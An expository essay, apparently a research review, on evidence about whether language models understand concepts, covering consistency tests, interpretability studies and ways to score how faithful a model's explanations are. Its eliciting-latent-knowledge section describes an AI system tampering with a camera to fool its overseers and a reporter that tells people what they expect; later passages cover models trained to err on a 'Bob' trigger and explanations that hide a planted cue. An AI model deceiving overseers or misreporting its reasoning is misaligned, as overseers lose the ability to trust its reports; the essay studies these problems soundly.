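After defining a concept correctly, the models misclassified about 27.5% of examples and failed 40% of the time on both the generating and editing tasks. Mancoridis and colleagues report the classification result as a failure score of 0.55 because guessing on a yes-or-no question is wrong half the time, and they doubled the error rate so that 1 would correspond to chance. The scores for generating and editing, both 0.40, are ordinary error rates.

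Some of these failures probably have little to do with the concept. In game theory, an outcome is Pareto optimal if no player could do better without another doing worse. Models had to show they could use this idea by writing a three-by-three table of payoffs with an exact number of Pareto-optimal outcomes. A model could understand the idea and still make a mistake in the table. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash failed every generation task in game theory, while Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet failed no generation tasks on psychological biases.

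Some of the answers treated as correct are also debatable. For the biases, models had to say whether the writer of a Reddit post showed, for instance, naive cynicism, and the researchers used the majority view of three psychologists as the correct answer. Error rates on this task ranged from 31% to 41%. In game theory, where the answers are much less open to opinion, DeepSeek-R1 misclassified 9% of examples.

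A more serious gap is that Mancoridis and colleagues did not give the tasks to a group of people. They give examples of mistakes that they think no person who understood the concept would make. But a potemkin is by definition a pattern of answers that no human would give, so we can't tell from the error rates alone how many of the failures were potemkins.

They tested whether a single definition was too easy a keystone. They simulated stricter exams that also required several correct classifications, and checked whether the models that passed could answer ten more questions without a mistake. The stricter exams helped only modestly. But ten correct answers in a row is a demanding standard, since a model that is right 90% of the time would meet it only about 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35).

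### Models that disagree with themselves

A model might fail these tasks because its representation of the concept is consistent but wrong, or because it has no stable representation at all. To find out which, Mancoridis and colleagues had nine models write five true and five false examples of each concept. In a separate query, they showed each model its own examples and asked whether they were genuine. A model with a consistent but wrong representation of a slant rhyme, or near-rhyme, should still classify its examples the same way it did when it wrote them.

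The models contradicted themselves in 11% of cases, which the paper doubles and reports as 0.22. The rate was 32% for GPT-4o but under 2% for o3-mini, an OpenAI model trained to reason before answering. DeepSeek-R1, another reasoning model, contradicted itself in 2% of cases, compared with 6.5% for DeepSeek-V3, which does not reason at length by default. Much of the contradiction therefore seems to have come from models that answered without reasoning first.

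Mancoridis and colleagues also built an automatic test that needs no human labels beyond an existing set of exam questions. When a model answered one of these questions correctly, they had it write five related questions, answer them, and grade its own answers. To catch models that approve of everything, they had each model write subtly wrong answers and grade those too. In 31% of cases, the model rejected an answer it had meant to be correct or accepted one it had meant to be wrong. The paper doubles this rate and reports it as 0.62.

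In one case, Claude correctly answered that people who share great-grandparents but not grandparents are second cousins. It then wrote a question asking how two people are related if one's father's grandfather was the brother of the other's mother's grandfather. It answered that they were third cousins, which is right because they share great-great-grandparents, but it marked this answer wrong when grading it.

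Mancoridis and colleagues call the result a lower bound on potemkin understanding. They reason that every disagreement involves an error, either in the answer or in the grade, while the test misses wrong answers that the model then approves. But the result is a lower bound only if every error it counts is a misunderstanding. Some may be careless slips, and the instructions required models to reject any answer whose reasoning was not completely correct, which could lead a strict grader to reject good answers. The results give some reason to suspect this, since the reasoning model o3-mini, which almost never contradicted its own examples, scored 0.66 on this test and GPT-4o scored 0.46, where higher is worse.

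All these models date from 2024 and early 2025, and nobody seems to have published a rerun on newer ones, so the error rates are weak evidence about current models. The method is still useful because it can show when a model's use of a concept doesn't match its explanation of it.

### Easy questions asked repeatedly

The best recent evidence on simple tasks comes from *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), in which Google researchers tested whether a model that can do an easy task does it every time, rather than asking for definitions. They tested 18 models, 16 of which came out after they had finished writing the questions.

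The exam has 544 questions in 136 groups of four. Each group has an original question and three variants that change names, wording or details of a picture but keep the same task. One question shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many of the mugs in front have no steam. Each model attempts every question six times, without tools.

The consistency score for a question is the chance that four attempts, drawn at random from the six, are all correct. If c of the six are correct, this is C(c,4)/C(6,4), where C(n,4) is the number of ways to choose four things from n. For c = 5, the score is 5/15, or one third. The group's score is the product of its four questions' scores, so a single wrong answer in 24 attempts reduces it from 1 to one third.

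On a single try, the five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly. Their consistency scores averaged 86%, and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the highest, at 92.4%. If that model's errors had been spread randomly across questions, it would have answered only about 70% of them correctly on all sixteen attempts. It did better because its errors were concentrated in a few questions that it nearly always got wrong.

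Failing one version of a question only weakly predicted failing the other three, whereas a model that lacked the concept should fail all four. In most groups where any of the twelve best models failed, only one question caused trouble. Kelly and colleagues conclude that leading models usually have the ability but do not always apply it. Different models also tended to fail on the same version. In one group about spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 models failed the same version, which may have been harder than its writers thought.

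Misperceiving a picture, such as by miscounting objects or misjudging a direction, accounted for 73% of wrong answers. A model that miscounts the mugs in a picture may still understand what a mug is. Longer reasoning helped little with such errors. Raising the reasoning effort of Google's Gemini 4 Carbon from low to high increased its consistency from 55.1% to 97.5% on mathematical and symbolic tasks, but only from 66.8% to 69.9% on visual ones.

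Other errors are more relevant to understanding. In 8% of wrong answers, the model accepted a false premise or gave the standard solution to a familiar puzzle even though the question had changed a crucial detail. One would expect such errors from a model that relies on memory. Another 132 failures, mostly by the smallest models, were slips in simple text procedures. In 42 of these, the model worked out the right result step by step but then wrote a different final answer, so its written reasoning did not determine its answer.

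The researchers kept only questions that at least one model had got wrong, so these figures do not measure how often models fail in everyday use. People scored 90.8% on the original question in each group, lower than the best models' single-try scores, even though the researchers had removed questions that fewer than three of four people solved. The researchers did not have people repeat the variants, so there is no human consistency score to compare with the models' scores.

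Kelly and colleagues also found that models tended to do worse on the types of question that people did better on, with a correlation of −0.64 between human and model accuracy across 19 types. People did worst on logical deduction, which models almost always got right, and did well at counting objects, which models did poorly at. Giving models human exams assumes that they fail where people do, and these results are some evidence against that.

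The opposite happened in a study of abductive reasoning, which means inferring the most likely explanation for a set of facts. *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026) compared people and models on 160 problems and found a correlation of 0.67. People averaged 84.6% on problems that at least three quarters of the models solved, but only 48.7% on problems that at least three quarters failed. Models seem to make human-like mistakes on some tasks but not others, so an exam written for people could be a fair test of models in one subject and misleading in another.

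### Arguing well and judging arguments badly

Debates test understanding in a less artificial way, because the speaker has to respond to whatever the opponent says. In *The Thin Line Between Comprehension and Persuasion in LLMs*, de Wynter and Yuan (2026) had models debate people and then tested the models' understanding of the same debates. The models argued coherently and could change the minds of participants and audiences, but they failed to show that they understood how good an argument was or whether a claim had premises to support it. The study first appeared in July 2025, so we probably can't infer much from it about the newest models.

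In the rhyme example, GPT-4o described the rule correctly but failed to follow it. In the debates, the models could argue but could not analyse arguments. The debate result is weaker evidence against understanding than it may seem, since plenty of people argue well without being able to identify premises, which is why logic courses teach that skill. De Wynter and Yuan themselves question whether someone who can keep up a convincing dialogue must also show they know what they are talking about.

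In *Evaluating the Capabilities of LLMs for Persuasive Dialogue*, Robinson, Williams and colleagues (2026) staged 192 debates between people and models on a British political topic. They collected 9,702 judgements of which side was more persuasive, and used a formal theory of argument to decide who had won logically. Models dominated the persuasiveness ranking but did much worse under the formal rules, where people remained competitive. Letting models look up information or work in teams widened the gap. Asking readers whether a model's explanation is convincing may therefore be a poor way to judge whether its reasoning is sound.

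### A proof with a new construction

The strongest behavioural evidence on the other side comes from mathematics. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released one of its models' results on 372 problems, including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. The conjecture concerns problems such as Max Cut, which involves dividing the points of a network into two groups so that as many links as possible run between the groups. Nobody knows a fast way to find the best division of a large network, so programs approximate it. The proof implies that for many such problems, doing even slightly better than a standard approximation method is NP-hard, which most computer scientists take to mean that no fast method exists.

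In *The Mathocalypse*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) published the first reactions of his wife, Dana Moshkovitz, a specialist who had worked towards a proof for years. She wrote that the proof "invents a completely new bizarre code with a noise test". In this field, a code is a way of writing information with so much redundancy that a few spot checks can detect errors. The proof used neither of the two well-known codes she mentioned, the long code and the short code.

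This is very hard to reconcile with the view that models only repeat or slightly vary what they have read. The model had surely learned from earlier work on the problem, and people were still making progress on it. Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof* (2026) describes three researchers who rushed to publish their own milestone result when they heard rumours of the AI proof. But the model could not have found the new code in that literature. Readers also don't have to judge the proof by how convincing it sounds, because Lean, a program that checks every logical step, has certified it.

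Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) note in *On mass-produced math* that OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems and reported results on roughly 9% of them. Luck is still a poor explanation for those results, because only 21% were counterexamples, which a program can sometimes find by trying many cases, and most of the others were general proofs. But with that success rate, nobody could count on the model to solve any particular problem.

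*The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (Aaronson, 2026) describes a further case, from November, in which Levent Alpöge used Anthropic's models to prove the generalised Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture closely tied to the distribution of prime numbers. The proof runs to 17.4 million lines of Lean code, which a computer can check but no person could read in full.

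The model's explanation of the Unique Games proof was much worse than the proof itself. Moshkovitz found the paper so badly written that she could not read it without AI help. It used earlier results without explaining why they applied, and many of its citations were irrelevant. She had to ask another model for a clear statement of what one component did, and that model pieced it together from claims scattered through the paper. People have had to simplify other AI-written proofs too. A model can therefore do something well without explaining it well, and GPT-4o's rhyme shows that a model can also give a good explanation of something it fails to do.

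### Performance and competence

A test result is weaker evidence about understanding when something else could have produced it. Millière and Buckner's distinction between performance and competence implies that the models that miscounted mugs may have failed only because the test also required accurate visual perception.

A single success can therefore be much stronger evidence than a single failure. One new proof of a hard theorem is strong evidence of mathematical ability, because nobody proves such a theorem by accident. One failure to complete a rhyme is weak evidence that a model doesn't understand rhyme, especially if it had to answer without reasoning first. Repeated failures are stronger evidence when the researcher has removed other difficulties from the task. But understanding a concept also means using it correctly across situations, which a single success cannot establish.

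Researchers can rule out particular shortcuts by controlling what a model learns from. Millière and Buckner describe an experiment with models trained only on sentences in which the verb stood next to its subject. These models still chose the right verb form when many words separated the verb from its subject, which they could not have copied from their training text. Researchers can rarely control the training text of commercial models, which learn from enormous collections that their developers usually keep private.

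Even a well-designed test of this kind does not show whether a model reaches its answers as a person would. In two experiments in *Large language models persuade without planning theory of mind*, models were better than people at persuading human targets. In another experiment, models did worse than chance when they had to find out the target's mental states for themselves, while people did moderately well. The study concludes that one can persuade people without reasoning explicitly about what they believe or want, for instance through rhetorical technique. The models' success at persuasion is therefore evidence of human-like understanding if that means being able to do what people can do, but not if it means doing so by similar reasoning.

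The same limit applies to self-explanations. A researcher can't check GPT-4o's explanation of why it wrote "soft" against a textbook, as they could its definition of ABAB rhyme. Changing the poem and seeing how the answer changes would give some clues, but the researcher would have to examine the model's activations to find out whether it had represented the rhyme scheme at all when it chose the word.

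## What training builds inside a model

To study how GPT-4o chose "soft", a researcher would look in its activations for a representation of the requirement that the missing word rhyme with "out", change that representation, and check whether the model then chose a different word. Researchers have run similar experiments on several models, most of them small. Some contain structures that look a lot like understanding, while others do a task almost perfectly without the expected structure.

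### Three ways of looking inside

A probe reads information out of a model's activations. The simplest kind, a linear probe, takes an activation x and calculates

score = w · x + b

The dot product w · x multiplies each number in x by the corresponding weight in w and adds up the results. Researchers find w and b by training the probe on labelled examples, such as activations from texts that mention politicians and texts that don't. If the score is positive, the probe predicts that the text mentions a politician. If its predictions are right for new texts, the activations contain information about whether a text mentions a politician, and w gives the direction of that information in activation space.

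A probe can succeed even if the model doesn't use the information the probe detects. Activations contain a lot of information that never affects the output, and a powerful enough probe may compute something that the model never computed. The probe may also have learned to detect something broader, such as politics in general or people, instead of its intended target.

An intervention tests whether the model uses the information an activation seems to represent. The researcher runs the model twice on the same input and changes only an activation, so any difference in the output must come from that change. Millière and Buckner add that the output should change in a way that fits what the activation supposedly represents, as the verb did in the example about the keys to the cabinet. Deleting a large part of a model reveals very little, because it would make any model's output worse.

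Circuit tracing follows many features at once, from the prompt to the output. In a method Anthropic published in 2025, researchers replace parts of the model with a stand-in built from features that people can label. They calculate how much each active feature contributes to later features and to the next token. Because the stand-in only approximates the model, they check the diagram of these contributions by intervening on the original model.

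### A feature for the Golden Gate Bridge

Beckmann and Queloz illustrate conceptual understanding, the lowest of their three tiers, with a feature that Anthropic researchers found in Claude 3 Sonnet in 2024. Such features are hard to find because a model represents many more features than it has artificial neurons, so each neuron helps represent many features. The values of these neurons make up an activation. The researchers used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites each activation as a much longer list of numbers, nearly all of them zero. Ideally, each number in this list stands for one feature.

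One of these features responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and in pictures, and it reached its highest values only when the bridge was present. To test whether the model used the feature, the researchers fixed it at ten times its normal maximum, an intervention called steering. When asked about its physical form, Claude normally said it had none, but the steered model answered "I am the Golden Gate Bridge" and described its towers and cables.

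The intervention matters because sparse autoencoders can mislead. Beckmann and Queloz cite work suggesting that some of the features these tools find are statistical artefacts, and researchers have found features that look interpretable even in networks with random, untrained parameters. Steering shows that the bridge feature affects what Claude writes, but it is weaker evidence of how Claude uses the feature in ordinary conversation, where the feature's value never comes near the ten times maximum used in steering.

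### An internal Othello board

The classic evidence for the second tier, understanding the state of the world, comes from the board game Othello. Two players take turns placing discs on an 8-by-8 board, and each move flips any opposing discs it traps in a line between two of the player's own. One move can flip many discs, so a list of past moves does not directly show who holds which square.

In 2023 Kenneth Li and co-authors trained a small transformer only on lists of moves. It learned to produce legal moves nearly every time, even in games that began with an opening move they had kept out of the training data. That opening accounts for a quarter of all possible games.

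They then trained probes to read the state of each square. Linear probes for "black" and "white" did badly. More powerful probes had error rates as low as 1.7%, but they might have worked out the board themselves. Neel Nanda and co-authors removed much of this doubt by showing that linear probes could read almost perfectly whether a disc was "mine" or "yours", from the point of view of the player about to move. When either team changed a disc in the model's activations, the model produced moves that were legal only on the altered board. It was therefore using an internal board, although nobody had shown it one or told it the rules.

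### Directions without a coherent map

Legal moves are weaker evidence of an internal board than they seem. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a version of Connect Four in which players drop discs into seven columns until the whole board is full. If the columns are 1,000 discs high, a model that gives each column a probability of 1/7, regardless of earlier moves, suggests legal moves in more than 99% of positions, because columns are rarely full.

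They therefore tested models on longer continuations. If two sequences of moves lead to the same position, a model that tracks positions should allow the same continuations after both. The researchers call this test compression. Their distinction test checks whether the model allows different continuations after sequences that lead to different positions.

"Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model" tested transformers trained on directions for taxi rides in Manhattan. Each training example gave a starting point, a destination and a series of compass directions, like "north" or "east". One model learned from shortest routes, one from routes that were shortest under slightly altered street lengths, and one from random walks through the streets. The first model found the true shortest route for 97% of new trips. In all three models, nearly every predicted turn was legal, and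 a linear probe identified the current intersection from the activations more than 90% of the time.

The models did much worse on the new tests. On compression, where 1 is perfect, the shortest-route model scored 0.10 and the random-walk model 0.50. When the researchers drew the map implied by the random-walk model's directions, it included streets that ran in impossible directions or would need bridges to pass over others. To check whether ordinary mistakes could explain this, they added errors to correct directions at the same rate, and the resulting map was much closer to the real one.

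A driver forced off the planned route needs a map. The researchers simulated such detours by sometimes replacing a model's chosen turn with another legal one. With a 1% chance of a detour at each turn, the share of valid routes from the shortest-route model fell from 99% to 69%, and with a 10% chance it fell to 8%. The random-walk model still produced valid routes 97% of the time when half its turns were detours, even though its map was also incoherent. An incoherent map therefore does not always make a model fail after detours. Training data also matters, and a model trained only on shortest routes has seen no examples of trips that leave the shortest path.

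This study also shows why probing is not enough. The probes could read the location from the activations of all three models, yet the models often treated two routes to the same place as if they led to different places.

### Which parts of the board a model learns

Vafa and colleagues ran the same tests on the Othello models. The model trained on randomly generated games passed, but the one trained on championship games did badly and failed immediately when the researchers forced it to make unexpected moves. Other researchers concluded that the Othello model uses a "bag of heuristics", many local rules that sometimes conflict. For instance, one rule updates certain squares only when a player moves to A4 and particular neighbouring squares are occupied.

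In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) studied what models learn most easily after next-token training. They trained an Othello model further to output the whole board. When the model got the board wrong, its answer often allowed exactly the same legal moves as the real board. They concluded that the model had often recovered just "enough of" the board to work out which moves were legal.

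The researchers also trained transformers to judge whether black or white had more discs on the board. One that had first learned to predict moves was right 96% of the time, compared with 75% for one that started from scratch. It had evidently learned a good deal about the board from predicting moves, even if what it learned was incomplete.

*Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn, 2026) explains why a model would learn some squares better than others. Training directly rewards the model for representing a square that affects the next legal move, because this helps with the current prediction. Representing other squares can still help with later predictions, because attention lets later positions use information from earlier ones. The model also uses the same parameters at every position, so a skill it learned where a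 square affected the next move carries over to positions where it doesn't.

Rofin and colleagues retrained an Othello model and measured how much each of these effects contributed. The direct reward had no detectable effect on how well the model learned squares that were irrelevant to the next move, but the other two effects helped it learn them. As a result, probes read these squares less accurately than relevant ones but better than chance. This explains both the internal board that early studies found and the gaps that later studies found in it.

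### Addition on a circle

Beckmann and Queloz's main example of principled understanding, the highest tier, is a one-layer transformer that Nanda and colleagues trained in 2023 to add numbers modulo 113. Addition modulo 113 works like adding hours on a clock, but with numbers from 0 to 112. For example, 55 + 71 = 126, and subtracting 113 leaves 13. The training data included only some of the possible sums and did not state the rule.

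It learned to treat each number as an angle. If w = 2π/113, the angle wa takes the number a to its place on a circle, and adding two numbers means adding their angles. Going past 112 brings one back to 0, so the circle takes care of the subtraction. The model does not add the angles directly. It represents each number by the cosine and sine of its angle and combines them according to a formula from school trigonometry:

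cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)

For a = 55 and b = 71, the angles are about 175.2° and 226.2°, and the formula gives

(−0.997)(−0.692) − (0.083)(−0.722) ≈ 0.690 + 0.060 = 0.750

This is the cosine of 41.4°, the angle for 13. It is also the cosine of the angle for 100, so the model needs the matching formula for the sine to tell them apart:

sin(w(a+b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb)

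It then gives every possible answer c a score of cos(w(a+b−c)), which is 1 when c is correct and lower otherwise.

One circle is not precise enough, because 14 would score 0.998, almost as much as the correct answer, 13. The model therefore uses five circles on which the numbers go round at different speeds. Two circles, with speeds of 1 and 30 chosen for illustration, show why this helps. On the faster circle, 14 scores only about −0.10, but 28 scores 0.99. On the slower circle, 28 scores 0.67. The two scores add up to 2 for 13, about 1.67 for 28 and about 0.90 for 14.

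Early in training, the model got every sum in its training data right but did badly on new ones. After about 10,000 passes through the data, its accuracy on new sums jumped to nearly 100%, a sudden improvement that researchers call grokking. To find out what had changed, the team disabled parts of the model at different points in training. They disabled the circle mechanism to measure how well the model did from memory, and everything else to measure how well the mechanism did alone.

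The change inside the model was gradual. The model first memorised the training sums and then slowly built the circle mechanism alongside the memorised answers. Training also penalised large parameters, and once the mechanism worked, this penalty removed the memorised answers, which were no longer needed. Accuracy on new sums jumped during this last stage, when the memorised answers no longer interfered with the mechanism. Without a pressure towards simpler solutions, the models did not reliably make this change.

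This is strong evidence that training on prediction can produce more than memorisation, but weaker evidence about human-like understanding, because the model can only add numbers modulo 113.

### Predicting orbits without Newton's law

In the seventeenth century, Johannes Kepler accurately described planetary orbits as ellipses, and Isaac Newton later explained them with a law of gravity that also applies to much else. Vafa and colleagues asked whether a transformer trained to predict orbits would learn that law.

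They simulated ten million solar systems and trained the model to predict the planets' next positions. Its predictions for new systems were almost perfect, with an R² above 0.9999. (R² is 1 for a perfect fit and 0 for predictions no better than always guessing the average.) They then trained it further on examples of the gravitational force on each planet. Newton's law says that

F ∝ m₁m₂/r²

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the planet and the sun and r is the distance between them. A model that already represented this law should have needed only a few examples.

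The model predicted the force poorly. The researchers used a program that searches for formulas to find the law its predictions followed, and the program found a different law for each of five samples of solar systems. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which does not depend on distance. As a check, they applied the same procedure to a simple method that had the true masses and positions and copied its answers from the most similar known cases. The procedure then recovered Newton's law all five times.

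A light planet and a heavy one follow the same orbit, so the model could not have learned a planet's mass from its path. To make the test fair, the researchers included two true forces from each test system in the further training. Only the distance varied within a system, and the model still failed.

They also gave a smaller test to three language models of the time, OpenAI's o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each received a planet's path with 10 of the 450 forces filled in and had to supply the rest. Most results were poor, though Newton's law surely appeared many times in all three models' training data. But the prompt did not say that the numbers were forces, so the models may have failed to recognise the problem rather than to apply the law.

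In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) attribute the orbit model's failure to how it received its data. The 2025 study divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and made each interval a token. The model therefore had to learn that neighbouring intervals are close together, and it learned this only roughly. Points on a circular orbit came out as four blurred clouds. The model could not find a law that depends on distance without being able to tell how far apart two things are.

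Liu and colleagues trained new models on the coordinates themselves, adding small random errors so that the models learned to cope with their own mistakes. When a model could see the previous 100 positions, linear probes could read the size and shape of the ellipse almost perfectly, with an R² of about 0.998, and the force with an R² of about 0.9. When it could see only two positions, the R² was about 0.999 for the force and about 0.9 for the ellipse. The model that saw 100 positions was therefore closer to Kepler's description of orbits as ellipses, and the model that saw two was closer to Newton's description in terms of force.

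This shows that transformers can encode the quantities in Newton's law, but Liu and colleagues used only probes, so they did not show that the models calculate orbits from the force. They also chose two positions because they already knew that Newton's law needs only two. The models with longer memories made better predictions, so training for accuracy alone would favour Kepler's description.

That may also explain why the addition model learned a principle and the orbit model did not. Both training procedures penalised large parameters, and the circle mechanism was a simple way to get every sum right. But a model can predict orbits very well by continuing an ellipse, so training on prediction doesn't push it to learn the force behind the orbit. Newton's law becomes useful for explaining things other than orbits, which the model never had to do.

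### Choosing a rhyme in advance

Planning seems especially hard to get from a system that writes one token at a time. In 2025 Anthropic researchers used circuit tracing to see how Claude 3.5 Haiku completed a rhyming couplet. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model continued "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active before it had written any of the second line, which suggests it didn't wait until the end of the line to look for a rhyme. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" feature, the model wrote a line ending in "habit". When they activated a feature for "green" instead, it wrote a line that led up to "green".

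Rofin and colleagues found evidence against planning in Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model. They deleted individual features and measured whether this mainly affected the next token or later ones. The features that best predicted upcoming tokens mainly affected the next token. If the model were planning ahead, they should mainly have affected later ones. The researchers conclude that the model's activations contain information about future tokens because the features that help with the next token also tend to be relevant to those that follow.

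These findings are compatible. Rofin and colleagues averaged over ordinary text, in which a writer rarely has to choose a word several words ahead, whereas a rhyming couplet requires it. Claude 3.5 Haiku may also be a more capable model. The rhyme experiment shows that a model trained to produce one token at a time can choose a word before writing the words that lead up to it, but it doesn't show how often this happens.

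### Many mechanisms at once

Large models rarely rely on a single mechanism. To add 36 and 59, Claude 3.5 Haiku uses one mechanism to estimate the answer at around 92 and others to work out its last digits. Together they give 95. When asked how it did the sum, however, the model describes carrying the one. To complete "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", Claude uses one pathway that favours sports in general and another that links Jordan to basketball.

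Beckmann and Queloz compare a language model to a huge committee whose members vary greatly in expertise and mostly work alone. Worse mechanisms can override a good one. For instance, researchers found a mechanism in one model for judging whether an argument is logically valid, but the model was less likely to accept a valid argument that classified apples as institutions, because other mechanisms responded to the argument's absurd content.

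Millière and Buckner describe experiments in which people, like models, are more willing to accept an invalid argument if they believe its conclusion. So mixing shortcuts with general rules does not by itself make a model's understanding different in kind from ours. Beckmann and Queloz think the important difference is that people can notice and override their shortcuts, and try to explain as much as possible with a few principles, while models seem to have little central control of this sort.

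This argument is less convincing for models that reason before they answer, since they can check a first attempt and correct it. OpenAI's o3-mini, one such model, contradicted its own examples of a concept much less often than GPT-4o did. But checking an answer in writing doesn't necessarily change the model's underlying mechanisms, and nobody has shown that it makes models prefer simpler explanations.

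This mixture of mechanisms also makes it harder for a model to explain its answers, because an explanation that names only one mechanism can be true and still leave out most of what happened. A fully faithful account of how the model adds 36 + 59 would have to mention both the rough estimate and the last digits, and few users would recognise it as a method of addition.

### From small models to large ones

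Researchers study small models because they can control the training data and know the right answer in advance. In the Othello experiments, for example, they knew what the board looked like, so they knew what to probe for. For most subjects a large model writes about, nobody has an equally exact description of what it should represent.

A positive result in a small model shows that next-token training can produce a certain structure, but researchers have to examine a large model to find out whether it has that structure too. They have done so in a few cases. Later work found similar internal representations of the board in larger language models trained on Othello, and language models that do ordinary addition also seem to represent numbers on several circles. But the small addition model had nothing else to learn and went through the same sums thousands of times, while a large model has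 many other things to learn and much more room to memorise.

The orbit model's failure does not show that a model trained on physics textbooks lacks Newton's law, because the orbit model learned only from coordinates. The street-map models do show that a model can lack a coherent map even when it performs almost perfectly and a probe can read its location. The same could be true of a large model, so neither its accuracy nor a successful probe is enough to show that it has a coherent map.

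## How to score an explanation when the true reasons are hidden

Researchers could check the Othello models against the real board, but they have no similar record of why a large model preferred one job candidate to another. Shen, Wang and colleagues (2025) point out in *FaithCoT-Bench* that researchers cannot observe a model's internal reasoning, so they cannot directly check its chain of thought against that reasoning. Researchers instead use scores that they expect to be high when an explanation is faithful. None of these scores measures faithfulness itself, so a model trained to get a high score might learn to raise the score without making its explanations more faithful.

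### The problem of eliciting latent knowledge

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes a version of this problem in which the hidden facts are about the world. In its example, an AI system guards a diamond in a vault. Part of the system predicts what the vault's camera will show if the system carries out a plan, and people approve the plans whose predicted video looks good. Some plans are too complicated for people to follow, and one might tamper with the camera so that it shows the diamond in place after a thief has taken it. To predict that video, the system would have to represent the tampering internally, so in a sense it would know that the diamond was gone.

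Developers could train another part of the system, the reporter, to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" They can supply correct answers only for situations they understand, so they would train the reporter on those and hope that it stayed honest in harder ones. Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters that this training could produce. A "direct translator" puts into words what the system has represented about the diamond. A "human simulator" answers with what a person would conclude from the video. The two give identical answers whenever people can tell what is going on, so they have the same loss. They differ only when the video deceives people, which is when people most need an honest reporter. If the people labelling the training data sometimes make mistakes, training will even favour the human simulator, because it reproduces those mistakes.

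This is an argument about what could go wrong, and Christiano and colleagues say it isn't obvious which reporter training would find. Explanations could have the same problem. A model that reports its real reasons will get the same ratings as one that reports the reasons people expect, as long as people expect the real ones.

There is some evidence that a model's knowledge can be found even when its output is false. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models*, researchers trained models to make systematic errors only when the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt. Linear probes on the middle layers usually revealed the right answer anyway. But the researchers could check the probes against known answers, which is rarely possible for a model's reasons.

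### Human ratings

The simplest score is a person's rating of how good the explanation is. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) gives an example of how this rating can mislead. GPT-4 answered that it was hard to get a BLT in Casablanca, and explained that a BLT contains bacon and that Morocco is a Muslim-majority country where people don't often eat pork. The explanation is coherent and its facts are right. Anyone who believed it would expect GPT-4 to answer that pork belly is hard to find there too, but GPT-4 answered that it was not.

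Chen and colleagues tested whether more plausible explanations generally helped people predict a model's answers. They collected four explanations per question from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, had people rate their plausibility, and measured how accurately each explanation let someone predict the model's answers to related questions. Plausibility and prediction accuracy had a correlation of only 0.012, or 0.021 using ranks. Disagreement among the raters doesn't explain this, since their ratings correlated with each other at 0.39. Both models are now long out of date, but the study shows why human approval of an explanation is a poor substitute for testing its faithfulness.

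Expert raters also see only the text, not the process that produced it. Shen and colleagues had two experts label more than 1,000 chains of thought as faithful or unfaithful by looking for signs such as skipped steps and one-sided use of evidence. Their final agreement was high, with a Cohen's kappa of at least 0.81 in every subject (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance), but this was after they had discussed their disagreements and discarded cases they could not settle. If a model copied its answer from a cue and then wrote a flawless derivation, both experts would probably call the derivation faithful. They could also label a faithful explanation unfaithful. Skipped steps were the most common sign of unfaithfulness they recorded, but a text that skips a step may accurately describe a process that skipped it.

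### Admitting a planted cue

Researchers can get around the missing answer key by planting a reason themselves. They ask a question, then ask it again with a cue such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is A". If the model switches to A, the cue probably caused the switch, and a faithful explanation should mention it. The usual score is

admission rate = explanations that mention the cue ÷ answers that the cue changed

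Some versions also correct for answers that would have switched by chance. The formula ignores answers that the cue did not change, so a model that always claimed to be influenced would score a perfect 1, even though many of its claims would be false.

Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, therefore count false claims of influence as well as missed ones. One set of their cues changed about 35% of the answers that gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, gave to exam questions. Suppose that a cue changes 350 of 1,000 answers, and that the model's explanations turn out as follows:

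| | Model says the cue influenced it | Model does not say so | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cue changed the answer | 140 | 210 | 350 |
| Cue did not change the answer | 65 | 585 | 650 |

Recall, the share of real influences that the explanations report, is 140/350 = 0.40. The false-alarm rate is 65/650 = 0.10, so specificity, the share of uninfluenced answers explained without a false claim of influence, is 0.90. The explanations are correct about whether the cue influenced the answer in 140 + 585 = 725 cases, an accuracy of 72.5%.

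That accuracy is less impressive than it looks. A model that always wrote "the cue had no influence" would get 65% while never admitting anything. Hase and Potts use the geometric mean instead:

G-mean = √(recall × specificity) = √(0.40 × 0.90) = 0.60

A model that always denied influence would have a recall of 0, and one that always claimed it would have a specificity of 0, so both would have a G-mean of 0.

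Even a well-balanced cue score covers only one kind of failure. Luo, Nahian and colleagues (2026), in *A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time*, call an explanation incomplete if it leaves out something that influenced the answer, and unsound if it cites something that did not. An explanation that omits the cue is incomplete, but it can still be sound if everything it mentions influenced the answer.

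Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that researchers have too often treated such omissions as proof of unfaithfulness. They took chains of thought that a model had written after seeing a cue but that never mentioned it. They then gave the model the question without the cue, together with this reasoning. If p is the probability of the answer that the cue suggested, they calculated

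indirect effect = p(no cue, reasoning written with the cue) − p(no cue, original reasoning)

With the professor cue, this was above zero for all three small models on all three sets of questions, so the cue changed the answer partly through the reasoning. That doesn't make the reasoning a faithful explanation. A cue may lead a model to write a bad argument for A, and the argument may lead it to choose A, but a reader would still not learn why the model argued for A.

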